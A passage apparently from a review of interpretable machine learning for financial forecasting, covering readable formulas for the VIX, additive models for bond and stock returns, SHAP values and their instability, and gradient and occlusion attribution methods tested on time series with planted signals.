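|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2015 | 0.8297 | 0.1477 | 0 | 0.4756 | 28.91 | 21.0 |
| 2004–2017 | 0.8189 | 0.1660 | 0 | 0.2749 | 28.83 | 18.2 |
| 2004–2019 | 0.8255 | 0.1292 | 0.0377 | 0.1025 | 28.72 | 13.5 |

The forecasts differ by only 0.19 points, which isn't very surprising, since the three training sets share at least twelve years. But the resting level falls by a third, and a risk manager could easily take this as a sign that the market had become calmer in the long run.

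That conclusion would be wrong, or at least premature. The KAN that uses the last five days, fitted to the same data up to 2019, produced a formula with a resting level of 18.5 instead of 13.5, and its test error was less than 1% higher. The resting level depends on the small difference between 1 and the sum of the coefficients, so tiny changes in the coefficients change it a lot.

The formulas for data up to 2017 differ more fundamentally. Suppose the VIX has stood at 40 every day for a month. The formula with averages forecasts a slight fall, to 39.67. The formula for the last five days, whose coefficients add up to 1.005, forecasts a rise to 40.43. With the published coefficients, only the first formula ever predicts a return to normal from a steady VIX. Yet both had an R² of 0.9286 on the test data.

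This happens because yesterday's VIX, the day before's and the week's average usually move together, so training can shift weight from one to another with little effect on accuracy. Either formula shows exactly how its own forecasts are calculated, but its coefficients are much less reliable as descriptions of the VIX, and a user can't tell this from the formula itself.

### Adding stock returns

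Cho and colleagues next tested whether the previous day's S&P 500 return minus the Treasury bill rate improves the forecast. They fed this excess return and the existing forecast into a single-layer KAN, which is an additive model with two curves.

In eight of the nine set-ups, a lower return generally raised the forecast, but this time the curve bent, and it sometimes flattened or turned upwards after very large gains. To obtain a formula, the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line, which they acknowledge may introduce errors. Automatic replacement had sometimes picked a sine wave, which seemed meaningless. The automatic method picks the closest match from a list of elementary functions, even if none of them represents a sensible relation.

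The added input raised R² by between 0.0002 and 0.0017. The coefficient in one typical formula is −0.0523, so a 3% fall in the index raises the forecast by 0.16 points. Cho and colleagues see this as the leverage effect, the tendency of volatility to rise when share prices fall. But the VIX usually reacts on the day of the fall, so most of the effect is already in the latest VIX reading. The coefficient measures only the remaining effect on the following day, which is much smaller than volatility's full response to falling prices.

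### Corporate bonds and the claim that readability is free

The VIX is an easy case for readable models because a straight line is nearly enough. Curves and interactions can add more to forecasts of corporate bond returns. In *Glass Box Machine Learning and Corporate Bond Returns* (2024), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2026, Bell, Kakhbod and colleagues predict these returns from a large set of bond characteristics. They report state-of-the-art performance from an interpretable model and conclude that it overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their claim concerns readable structure in general, not neural networks in particular.

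The model contains nonlinear relations and interactions, notably with the term structure (how yields vary with maturity) and with uncertainty about the economy. These effects were stronger for small firms and for bonds with long maturities. The result for long bonds is plausible, since they lose more value when yields rise. Bell and colleagues also point out the practical benefit that a manager can see in advance what kinds of bonds the model will favour.

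State-of-the-art forecasts of corporate bond returns leave most of the variation unexplained. In *Predicting individual corporate bond returns*, Feng, He and colleagues call predictability strong based on an out-of-sample R² of 4.48%. Some of what a model learns may also be observable without the model, in a bond's carry, which is roughly the return its holder earns if market conditions stay the same. In *Harness Machine Learning with Carry*, Qiao, Shi and Zhu (2025) used machine learning to forecast only the price return and then added the carry, which was more accurate than forecasting the total return with machine learning. Carry would therefore be a good benchmark for any readable bond model, much as the naive forecast is for prices.

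Two studies of shares support the claim that models can be readable without losing accuracy. Sauer's *Essays on machine learning and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) finds that an additive model with two-way interactions achieves a Sharpe ratio comparable to full neural networks'. Half of the gain from machine learning came from the curves and half from the interactions. The curves mattered mainly for short-term technical indicators.

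In *AlphaGlass*, Bell, Kakhbod and colleagues (2026) train an additive model to maximize a portfolio's Sharpe ratio directly. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, each curve and interaction is a small neural network. Over a ten-year test period, the model's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary neural network, 0.30 for an EBM and 0.14 for a random forest.

AlphaGlass was designed around the portfolio objective as well as to be readable, so its lead over the neural network can't be credited to readable structure alone. The EBM is also readable, but it did slightly worse than the neural network. Ten years contain only 120 monthly returns, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.1.

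These results suggest that when the inputs are a table of meaningful characteristics and the signal is weak, curves and two-way interactions capture most of what a neural network can find. A more flexible model then has little to gain and is likely to fit noise. The results don't necessarily extend to raw sequences of prices or orders, and GATSM's loss on air quality is a reason for caution. The analyst-consensus model also had mixed results, gaining accuracy at twelve months and losing it at one.

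### Where exact readability runs out

A model with ten inputs has 45 possible two-way interactions, and one with the 91 company characteristics in AlphaGlass has 4,095. Developers keep only a few, and if several interactions fit about equally well, the choice may depend on chance. The division between curves and interactions is also partly a convention. In the bond example, the developer could move −0.05% from the maturity curve into the interaction for every 15-year bond. No forecast would change, but maturity alone would appear to have no effect on those bonds.

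Grouping the inputs makes such explanations more stable. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, a Bank of England paper, describes models that sort inputs into economic blocks and allow interactions only within a block, so each block has its own contribution to the forecast. For the VIX, a single "past volatility" block would remove the arbitrary split between yesterday's value and the weekly average. The user would lose detail, most of which the data couldn't support.

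Market relations can change over time, and neither grouping nor simpler curves can prevent that. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *International corporate bond returns*, find that machine learning predicted bond returns better before the COVID-19 pandemic than after it began, and better when business conditions were deteriorating. Feng and colleagues also find stronger predictability when growth is slow and investors are more averse to risk. A bond model's curves average over such periods, so they could describe the model perfectly and still overstate how strongly a wide credit spread predicts returns in a calm year.

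Readable inputs may also be poor explanations of events. Every input in the VIX formula is a past value of the VIX or an average of past values, which record how the market reacted to news but don't cause the next day's volatility. If the VIX jumps from 20 to 30 before a close election and makes the same jump after a bank fails, the formula gives the same forecast both times, although a risk manager would have good reason to expect different outcomes.

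## Shapley values: explaining trained models of order flow and stock returns

When a sum of curves or a short formula can't capture what drives a series, a developer can train an opaque network and then divide each of its forecasts among the inputs. The most popular way to do this is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. The rule is precise, but applying it to a forecaster requires deciding what it means to remove an input, and different decisions can produce different explanations.

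### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

The invented network from the deletion example forecasts +1.0% from all its inputs and 0% with everything masked. It forecasts +0.7% from the volatility readings alone and +0.2% from the other inputs alone. The volatility readings' contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. Adding them first raises the forecast by 0.7 points, while adding them second raises it by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1.0. Their Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.75. The other inputs add 0.2 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to the full forecast, including the 0.1 points that appear only when all the inputs are present.

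If v stands for the forecast from a given set of inputs, the value of input 1 out of two is:

φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could join. Many orders place the same inputs ahead of j, so the formula groups them:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With three inputs, for example, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the other two inputs alone, and 1/3 for both together.

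Hertel and colleagues list four properties that only this rule satisfies together. The contributions add up to the outcome, interchangeable inputs receive equal credit, an input that never changes the outcome receives none, and when two models are added, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two models.

An exact calculation needs a forecast for every possible set of inputs, so a model with 40 inputs needs 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, forecasts. SHAP software therefore uses shortcuts. The Permutation Explainer tries a small random sample of orderings of the inputs. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly. DeepExplainer works backwards through a neural network's layers and gives approximate values.

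LIME, another common method, makes small changes to the inputs of one case, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The simple model approximates the original model near that case, but its terms may not add up to the original model's forecast.

### What removing an input means

Most networks can't run with an input missing. SHAP software usually fills the gap with values from a background sample, such as earlier trading days, and averages the resulting forecasts. The alternative is to average the forecasts over values that are likely given the remaining inputs. The choice matters most when inputs are correlated.

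Suppose a model's forecast is 2·x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 1 today and 0 on average.

| | Fill in the average | Infer from the known input |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from neither | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast from x₁ alone | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast from x₂ alone | 0 | 2 |
| Forecast from both | 2 | 2 |
| Credit to x₁ | ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 |
| Credit to x₂ | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 |

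As in the earlier example of Treasury yields and bank shares, filling in the average shows which inputs the model uses, while inferring the missing value shows how informative each input is about the forecast. A developer who wants to know whether the model would still work after losing a data feed should fill in the average, which shows here that it would still work without x₂.

Filling in the average also runs the model on a case that never occurs, with x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 1. This is harmless for a linear formula, but a network's output on such a case may be meaningless. Hertel and colleagues point out that filling in calendar inputs independently can place Friday noon directly after Monday midnight. A market equivalent would be a very low VIX on the day of a crash. The other rule avoids impossible cases but requires estimating how all the inputs depend on each other.

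### Versions for time series

A forecasting model with a long look-back window has too many inputs to treat one by one. Hertel and colleagues calculate that the Permutation Explainer would need about 4.4 million model runs to explain one weekly electricity forecast with 2,184 inputs, even if it tried only ten orderings of the inputs. Several versions of SHAP therefore group inputs together. TimeSHAP assigns values to whole variables and time steps and replaces missing data with averages. WindowSHAP assigns values to stretches of time, and *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) assigns them to groups of series over segments of time. These versions are faster, but they can't show which inputs mattered within a group.

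In *TsSHAP*, Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) instead train boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to imitate a forecaster, using readable inputs such as last week's value or the month. TreeSHAP then computes Shapley values for the trees. These values are exact for the trees, but Rudin's objection applies in full, because the trees may reach forecasts similar to the original model's for different reasons.

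Hertel and colleagues avoid both sampling and imitation with SHAPformer, a transformer that removes an input by setting its attention weight to zero, so no information from it reaches the forecast. During training they hide each group of inputs half the time, which teaches the network to forecast from the rest. SHAPformer can then run on every combination of 13 input groups in 0.6 seconds, while the Permutation Explainer took about eight minutes to explain an ordinary transformer. Its forecast error was only 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's, but training took more than ten times as long.

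On artificial data with known importances, SHAPformer's values were close to the true ones for every input except the month. When two inputs are correlated, SHAPformer learns to forecast from either one and divides the importance between them. Hertel and colleagues argue that its explanations are therefore true to both the model and the data. However, SHAPformer can explain only its own forecasts, so a bank that already has a trained network would have to replace that network to get these explanations.

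### A network for prices and trades

Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, use SHAP to find a formula rather than to justify a forecast. Their data are trades in ten Nasdaq stocks in June 2024. Each trade has a signed volume, which is positive if the buyer initiated it and negative if the seller did, and a return, which is the price change up to the next trade. They try to predict both for the next trade.

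Five of the shares are "large-tick", meaning the gap between the buying and selling price is nearly always one tick, the smallest price step allowed. The gap averages between 1.7 and 6.3 ticks for the five "small-tick" shares. Naviglio and Lillo left out the first and last half hour of each day and the most extreme observations. They trained on the first half of the sample and tested on the second.

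Two models forecast returns and volume from the last 20 trades. One is a linear formula with 40 coefficients for each forecast, and the other is a network with three hidden layers and about 8,900 parameters. The network had a higher R² for returns on nine of the ten shares and for volume on seven.

To find out what the network had learned, they calculated SHAP values with DeepExplainer. The most recent trade had by far the largest values. A recent purchase raised the forecasts of both volume and return, as one would expect if purchases tend to follow one another and push the price up. The effect levelled off for large trades.

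The last return had a less obvious role, because its SHAP value in the network depended heavily on the direction of the last trade. This can't happen in a linear model, where an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its average. After a purchase, the return input raised the network's forecasts if the price had stayed the same and lowered them if the price had moved. One interpretation is that buying pressure continues until the price has adjusted to it.

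Naviglio and Lillo checked these patterns against the data by averaging what happened after each type of trade. The averages broadly matched the network's forecasts, although for large-tick shares the forecasts differed more between rises and falls than the averages did. This check supports the forecasts but not SHAP's division of them among the inputs, because market data don't record how much each input contributed. Naviglio and Lillo could have examined the division with a deletion test, but they don't report one.

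### From the network to a short formula

Naviglio and Lillo then wrote the patterns as a formula that uses only the last trade, with signed volume v and return r:

forecast return = a + A × tanh(β × v) + sign(v) × [C − D × tanh(λ × |r|)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Here, sign(v) is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, and |r| is the size of the return. The first tanh term represents the direct effect of volume. The bracket strengthens this effect when the price hasn't moved and weakens it when the price has moved a lot. A second formula of the same form predicts volume. Each formula has six parameters to estimate.

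Suppose a is 0, A is 0.4, C is 0.2 and D is 0.4, and the last trade was a purchase for which tanh(β × v) is 0.75. The volume term is then 0.30. If the price didn't move, the bracket adds 0.20 and the forecast is 0.50. If the price moved so much that tanh(λ × |r|) is 0.9, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.16 and the forecast falls to 0.14.

They also built a version that applies the same shapes to the last 20 trades, with older trades counting less. The table gives the out-of-sample R², averaged over the five shares in each group.

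| Model | Returns, large-tick | Returns, small-tick | Volume, large-tick | Volume, small-tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 trades | 6.1% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Network, 20 trades | 8.0% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| Formula, last trade | 10.0% | 6.9% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| Formula, 20 trades | 10.1% | 6.9% | 6.7% | 13.2% |

The formula for the last trade beat the linear model on every share, for both returns and volume. It also beat the network on returns for seven of the ten shares, but not for Intel, Apple or Tesla.

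A formula that merely summarized the network shouldn't forecast better than the network. A network of this size could imitate the formula closely, so its worse forecasts probably mean that it had fitted some noise as well as the pattern. The formula kept the pattern and dropped much of the noise. This result favors the formula, but it also means that the network was a weak benchmark. A better-trained network might have forecast better than the formula.

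How much SHAP contributed is also uncertain. Earlier research had found that purchases follow purchases and that the price impact of trades levels off. Averages from the raw data show the same shapes, including the difference between trades that moved the price and trades that didn't, so a researcher might have written a similar formula from the averages alone. Naviglio and Lillo reply that SHAP values, unlike averages, can separate the contribution of volume from that of returns.

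The formula may not separate them either. If β is large, tanh(β × v) nearly equals sign(v), and the data can determine only the sum of A and C. Raising A by 0.1 and lowering C by 0.1 would then leave every forecast almost unchanged while shifting credit from the return term to the volume term. This is most likely for small-tick shares, whose forecasts jump sharply between sales and purchases.

Even so, this is one of the better uses of a post-hoc explanation. Like the VIX formula, the new formula makes its own forecasts, so it no longer matters whether the SHAP values described the network faithfully. But the conditions were favourable, because there were only two series and most of the signal came from a single past trade, so a person could see the shapes on a few plots. The same approach would be much harder with the 237 predictors of the analyst-consensus model.

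The test also covers only about two weeks of one month. Forecasts with an R² of 10% on the next price change may not be profitable after a trader pays the gap between buying and selling prices. Much of what moves prices can't be known in advance. The unexpected part of the current trade's volume accounted for another 16% to 18% of the variation in returns that past trades left unexplained.

### Chinese shares and two rankings of the same inputs

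Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply SHAP to Chinese A-shares, the yuan-traded shares of mainland companies, in *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*. Their forecaster uses boosted trees instead of a neural network. This makes the case useful for judging SHAP because TreeSHAP calculates exact values, so sampling errors can't explain odd results.

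The model uses 13 monthly inputs to predict whether a share will beat the median return next month. Han and colleagues retrained it every month on the previous 60 months and tested it on the 55 months from December 2014 to June 2019. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser; random guessing would score 0.5. The tree-based model scored 0.547, and logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of the same inputs, scored 0.546.

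By this measure, there was almost no reason to use a model that needs SHAP. The trees did better than logistic regression in a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best forecasts and sold short the fifth with the worst, earning 2.38% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 2.23, against 1.92% and 1.34. But ranking shares within their industries raised the Sharpe ratio of logistic regression to 1.98. Few investors could have held either portfolio, because China restricts short selling.

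Han and colleagues measured importance by averaging the size of each input's SHAP values and by ablation, in which they removed a group of inputs, retrained the model and recorded the change in AUC.

| Group | Share of SHAP total | Change in AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum (returns over 3, 6 and 12 months) | 27.2% | −0.0032 |
| Turnover | 16.5% | −0.0037 |
| Company size | 16.4% | −0.0092 |
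| Profitability | 14.7% | −0.0051 |
| Valuation ratios | 10.7% | +0.0009 |
| Volatility | 7.8% | +0.0004 |
| Last month's return | 6.5% | −0.0015 |

Turnover, the proportion of a company's shares that change hands, has the largest SHAP score of any single input but comes third in the ablation, where company size comes first by a wide margin. The correlation between the two rankings of the seven groups is only 0.54.

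Han and colleagues explain that SHAP measures how heavily the trained model uses an input, whereas ablation measures how much accuracy falls when that input is removed. They conclude that momentum and volatility can partly replace turnover, but that no other input can replace size. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With seven groups, a correlation of 0.54 could easily arise by chance, and turnover and momentum differ by only 0.0005 in the ablation. A better test would be to remove turnover, momentum and volatility together. If they can replace each other, the accuracy lost should be greater than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately.

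A more basic limitation is that SHAP values measure how far an input moves the forecast, whether or not it moves it in the right direction. The valuation ratios supply a tenth of the SHAP total, yet the model was slightly more accurate without them. *TempShap* (2026) addresses this by dividing the squared error, instead of the forecast, among the inputs. Suppose the index in the earlier example fell 0.5% after the network forecast a rise of 1.0%. The squared error is 2.25, compared with 0.25 when all inputs are masked. By the same averaging as before, the volatility readings account for 1.475 of the 2.0 increase. This calculation requires knowing the outcome, so it can't help someone decide whether to trust today's forecast.

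*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) traces each input's influence from portfolio weights through to the Sharpe ratio after trading costs. Some inputs improved returns before costs but caused so much trading that they reduced returns after costs. Giving less weight to inputs with poor past contributions raised a neural network's Sharpe ratio from 0.58 to 0.83 over 2006–2024, mainly by halving the amount of trading. However, only about 10% of the yearly contributions were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

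### When an explanation contradicts earlier research

In Han and colleagues' SHAP plot, high turnover raises the forecast. To support the importance of turnover, they cite a 2021 study of the Chinese market by Chen, Chao and Wu, which found that high turnover lowers later returns. Han and colleagues don't discuss this difference in direction.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because one describes a model and the other describes the market. The trees estimate the effect of turnover alongside 12 other inputs, including size and momentum, and accounting for those inputs could change the direction of the effect. The periods and samples may also differ, or the trees may have learned something false.

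Survivorship bias is one source of error, because Han and colleagues left out delisted shares. They acknowledge that this may overstate returns but argue that it doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. That holds only if the missing companies resembled the rest. If many were small, heavily traded and later collapsed, leaving them out would make both small size and high turnover look safer than they were.

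Even the claim that high turnover raises this model's forecasts needs checking. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example from a heart disease model. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rose with age. But when the researchers increased one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. Changing age had also changed the SHAP values of other inputs, which a plot for age doesn't show. Such a plot is sure to match the model's response only if the model is additive, like the sums of curves in the previous section.

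A user of the A-share model should therefore raise the turnover input for some typical shares and check whether their forecasts rise. The user should then sort the shares by actual turnover and compare their later returns, including those of delisted companies. Without these tests, the SHAP plot is weak evidence about the model and no evidence that heavily traded shares do well. The same is true of any commentary that a language model writes from the SHAP values, however fluent.

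### Rankings that change with retraining

In the correlated example, the formulas 2·x₁, 2·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give identical forecasts whenever x₁ equals x₂, so they fit the training data equally well. But if SHAP replaces left-out inputs with their averages, it credits the two inputs with 2 and 0 in the first formula, 0 and 2 in the second, and 1 and 1 in the third. An analyst who retrains the model from a different random starting point could therefore get the opposite explanation for the same forecast.

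Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking of such inputs can, at the same time, be faithful to every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. In their four-line proof, one model relies more on x₁ and an equally good one relies more on x₂, so any fixed ranking that puts either input first is wrong about one of the models.

How often this matters depends on the data. On measurements of breast tumours, 87% of input pairs swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons between retrained neural networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Recalculating the SHAP values of a single network with different background samples made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the swapping came from differences between the networks. Some of it came from using different test data for each model, since the figure for boosted trees fell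 to 23% when the test data were fixed.

In a simulation of loan decisions, 43% of rejected applicants received a different main reason depending on which of 25 similar models the lender used. But on real data from Lending Club, a US lender, Caraker and colleagues found no pairs of inputs with an unstable ranking. Some inputs were strongly correlated, but one input in each pair was clearly more important than the other. Rankings become unstable only when inputs are both correlated and similarly important. Neighbouring days in a look-back window often meet both conditions.

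As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models and reporting ties where inputs can't be separated. *Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?* (2026) similarly averages the SHAP values of LSTM forecasts over several training runs and test periods. Averaging may take many models. For the most unstable pair of inputs in the tumour data, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The average also describes a family of models, so a portfolio manager who wants to know why the deployed network made today's forecast still needs that network's own SHAP values.

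### Questions that SHAP values can't answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general negative result. It covers methods whose scores add up to the prediction and combine linearly across models, including SHAP and the gradient-based method Integrated Gradients. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour.

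A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the forecast is 0 at the baseline and 1 at today's input. The SHAP value is then 1, whatever the model forecasts at other values of the input. If the input increased slightly from today's value, the forecast might rise or fall. A risk manager can't tell which from a positive SHAP value, although many people would read it as an answer.

The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but not that they happen in every network. Naviglio and Lillo's SHAP values, for example, led to a formula that worked on new data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. A risk manager who wants to know whether a forecast would hold if the VIX rose two points can raise that input by two points and rerun the model. This is simpler than SHAP and often more reliable, as long as the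 changed inputs are realistic.

Günther and colleagues propose keeping SHAP but requiring its provider to state what readers may conclude from it. SHAP values add up to the forecast minus its average, so if the forecast jumps between two similar cases, at least one SHAP value must jump too. Their explanation card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar cases and the range of changes in the prediction when an input varies. If the range is wide, the card includes a warning not to read the plot as the effect of that input. They demonstrate the cards on loans and medical diagnosis. Explaining a market forecast this way would be harder, because the 50 most similar days may come from periods in which the market behaved differently.

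These remedies rely on an honest provider. Günther and colleagues note that an adversary can manipulate SHAP, and filling in missing inputs offers a way to do it. Suppose a fund wants to hide that its model buys whatever has risen recently. The inputs include daily returns and their weekly average, which always agree in real data but often disagree after SHAP has replaced some of them. The fund could build a model that follows recent gains when the returns match the average and uses valuation ratios when they don't. Real forecasts would depend only on recent gains, while many of the runs behind the SHAP values would depend on valuation. A client who saw only the SHAP values could easily be fooled. Comparing the fund's forecasts with recent returns on real trading days would reveal the deception.

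## Gradients, deleted inputs and internal features: explaining a trained forecaster

Shapley values require forecasts for many combinations of inputs. Simpler methods change one input at a time, or change it only slightly. They suit forecasters with long look-back windows, where an analyst mainly wants to know which past days mattered. Researchers have also begun to examine the quantities a trained network calculates between its inputs and its forecast.

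### Three ways to score a past day

The gradient is the rate at which the forecast changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. If raising yesterday's return by 0.01 points raises the forecast by 0.002 points, the gradient is 0.2.

A gradient only describes how the network behaves very close to today's inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this problem using a function that rises and then levels off. A market version would be a forecast that equals yesterday's return, x, up to a maximum of 1%. If x is 2%, the forecast is 1% and the gradient is 0, because a slight change in x would make no difference. But if x had been 0, the forecast would have been 0 too, so x accounts for the entire 1%.

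Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to today's input x:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

The integral is the average gradient as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (today). With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole forecast. With any number of inputs, the attributions add up to the difference between today's forecast and the forecast at the baseline.

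Occlusion replaces one input, or a stretch of neighbouring days, with baseline values and records how much the forecast changes, without following the path. In the example, this also gives 1.

The methods can disagree when inputs interact. Suppose a forecast equals the smaller of two signals. Both signals are 0 at the baseline, and today they are 1 and 3, so the forecast is 1.

| Method | Capped return (2%) | Smaller signal (1) | Larger signal (3) |
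|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a forecast equals the smaller of two positive signals, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all the credit to the smaller signal, because it limits the forecast along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Occlusion gives each signal full credit, because replacing either one with zero reduces the forecast to zero, so the two scores add up to twice the forecast. Both sets of scores are correct, but a user who doesn't know which method produced them can't tell what they mean.

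### What to put in place of a price

Integrated gradients and occlusion both need a baseline input that represents "no information". A black image is a natural choice for pictures, but prices have no equivalent. Suppose a forecast is 0.8 × (last price) + 0.2 × (previous price). If the last price is 101 and the previous price is 100, the forecast is 100.8. Replacing the previous price with 0 lowers the forecast by 20, while replacing it with a realistic 99 lowers it by only 0.2.

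With a linear formula, the reader can convert one result into the other. A neural network trained only on prices between 80 and 120 is different, because its training didn't determine how it responds to a price of 0. That response is therefore little guide to how it uses ordinary prices. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about images, where a score may drop after deletion because the altered picture is unlike anything the network was trained on. Integrated gradients can have the same problem, because a path that starts from zero prices passes through windows in which the whole market trades at a tenth of today's level.

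Zero is a reasonable replacement for a deleted daily return, because it means the price didn't change. Many developers rescale prices so that zero represents the average price in the training data. But if an index has tripled since the training period, that average is an unrealistic value for yesterday's price.

*PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) makes small, smooth changes to the inputs instead of deleting them. It raises or lowers one value by a few per cent, changes the neighbouring values by less, and divides the resulting change in the forecast by the size of the input change. With one choice of settings, a 5% increase on one day is accompanied by increases of about 4.5% one day later and 1.8% three days later. The altered window remains plausible, but like the gradient, the method shows only how the forecast responds to small changes in today's inputs, not what the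 forecast would have been without them.

### Recurrent networks on the S&P 500

Freeborough (2022), in *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data*, replaced prices with a more realistic value, the average of the previous 91 days. The study compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simplified LSTM). Each network used 92 trading days of S&P 500 prices and trading volume to predict the closing price seven days ahead. The data cover 1984 to 2021.

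Freeborough used four methods: occlusion, integrated gradients, adding 1% noise to a day, and shuffling the past values of an input. In all three networks, the last three days mattered most and volume hardly mattered, receiving between 1.7% and 4.7% of the total importance in the shuffling test. The LSTM largely ignored everything except the last 15 days or so, while the GRU drew on much more of the window. In the simple network, older days alternately raised and lowered the forecast. The journal version, *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series* (2022), concludes that the methods work for financial forecasting.

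The three networks had almost identical test errors (1.83, 1.81 and 1.81 on the same percentage measure), so we can learn little about the market from how differently they used older data. The emphasis on the last three days may only mean that the networks had mostly learned to copy the latest price, and Freeborough doesn't check this by comparing them with the naive forecast.

The GRU gave some extra importance to the first few days of the 92-day window, perhaps because the network starts each window with an empty memory. Freeborough describes 92 days as a financial quarter and suggests that the market's strength at the start of a quarter helps to predict prices. But the window moves forward every day, so its first day can fall anywhere in a quarter, and 92 trading days last more than four months.

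Freeborough also found the results for individual forecasts too noisy to interpret, and so averaged them over many forecasts. The average doesn't help someone who wants to understand today's forecast.

### Planted answers

With real prices, nobody knows which readings an explanation should highlight. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, therefore created artificial data in which they chose the informative readings themselves. Each sample contained 50 series over 50 time steps. In a typical data set, they added 1 to a block of readings for one class of samples and subtracted 1 for the other, then trained networks to tell the classes apart. They combined ten arrangements of the informative readings with seven types of background noise to make 70 data sets.

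One study tested gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and several other methods on networks that classified more than 95% of samples correctly. Most methods found the right time steps but not the right series within them. If a time step contained any signal, nearly every series at that step received a high score. In a market model with 12 inputs, such a method might highlight all 12 on a day when only the VIX mattered. For LSTMs, deleting the readings with the highest scores reduced accuracy little more than deleting random ones.

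The same methods worked fairly well when Ismail and colleagues gave the data to an image network or rearranged it into a single series. The team concludes that the methods fail to separate importance over time from importance across series, but doesn't know exactly why.

Their remedy first masks each time step in turn and measures how much the attributions change. At the steps where the change is large, it then masks each series in turn. The final score is the product of the two results. The table shows how well three methods recovered the planted readings when applied to a convolutional network, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

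| Method | Block in a fixed position | Block in a moving position |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with the two-step remedy | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The remedy helped, but the scores remained far below 1. The remedy is also slow, because a window of 50 series and 50 steps requires up to 2,550 extra sets of attributions.

These networks had an easier task than a market forecaster has. If an explanation method misses a signal that allows 95% accuracy, it is unlikely to find one that predicts the direction of returns on 53 days in 100. The benchmark also tests classification, not forecasting. Zheng and colleagues have since built a test for forecasters in which each of four series has an even chance of containing a planted driver of its later values.

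### When deletion and planted answers disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that deletion tests and tests against planted answers often disagree, though a good explanation should do well on both. They planted a level shift, pulse, wave or trend in a single noisy series of 150 steps. Both classes had the same pattern, but it was stronger or longer in one of them.

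Explanations scored better against the planted answers for the class with the stronger or longer pattern on seven of the eight data sets, but their deletion scores were better for the other class on six of the eight. In one case, where the classes had waves of different heights, occlusion scored 0.68 against the planted answer for strong waves and 0.31 for weak ones, while its deletion scores were 0.23 and 0.56, respectively. Across individual samples, the correlation between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

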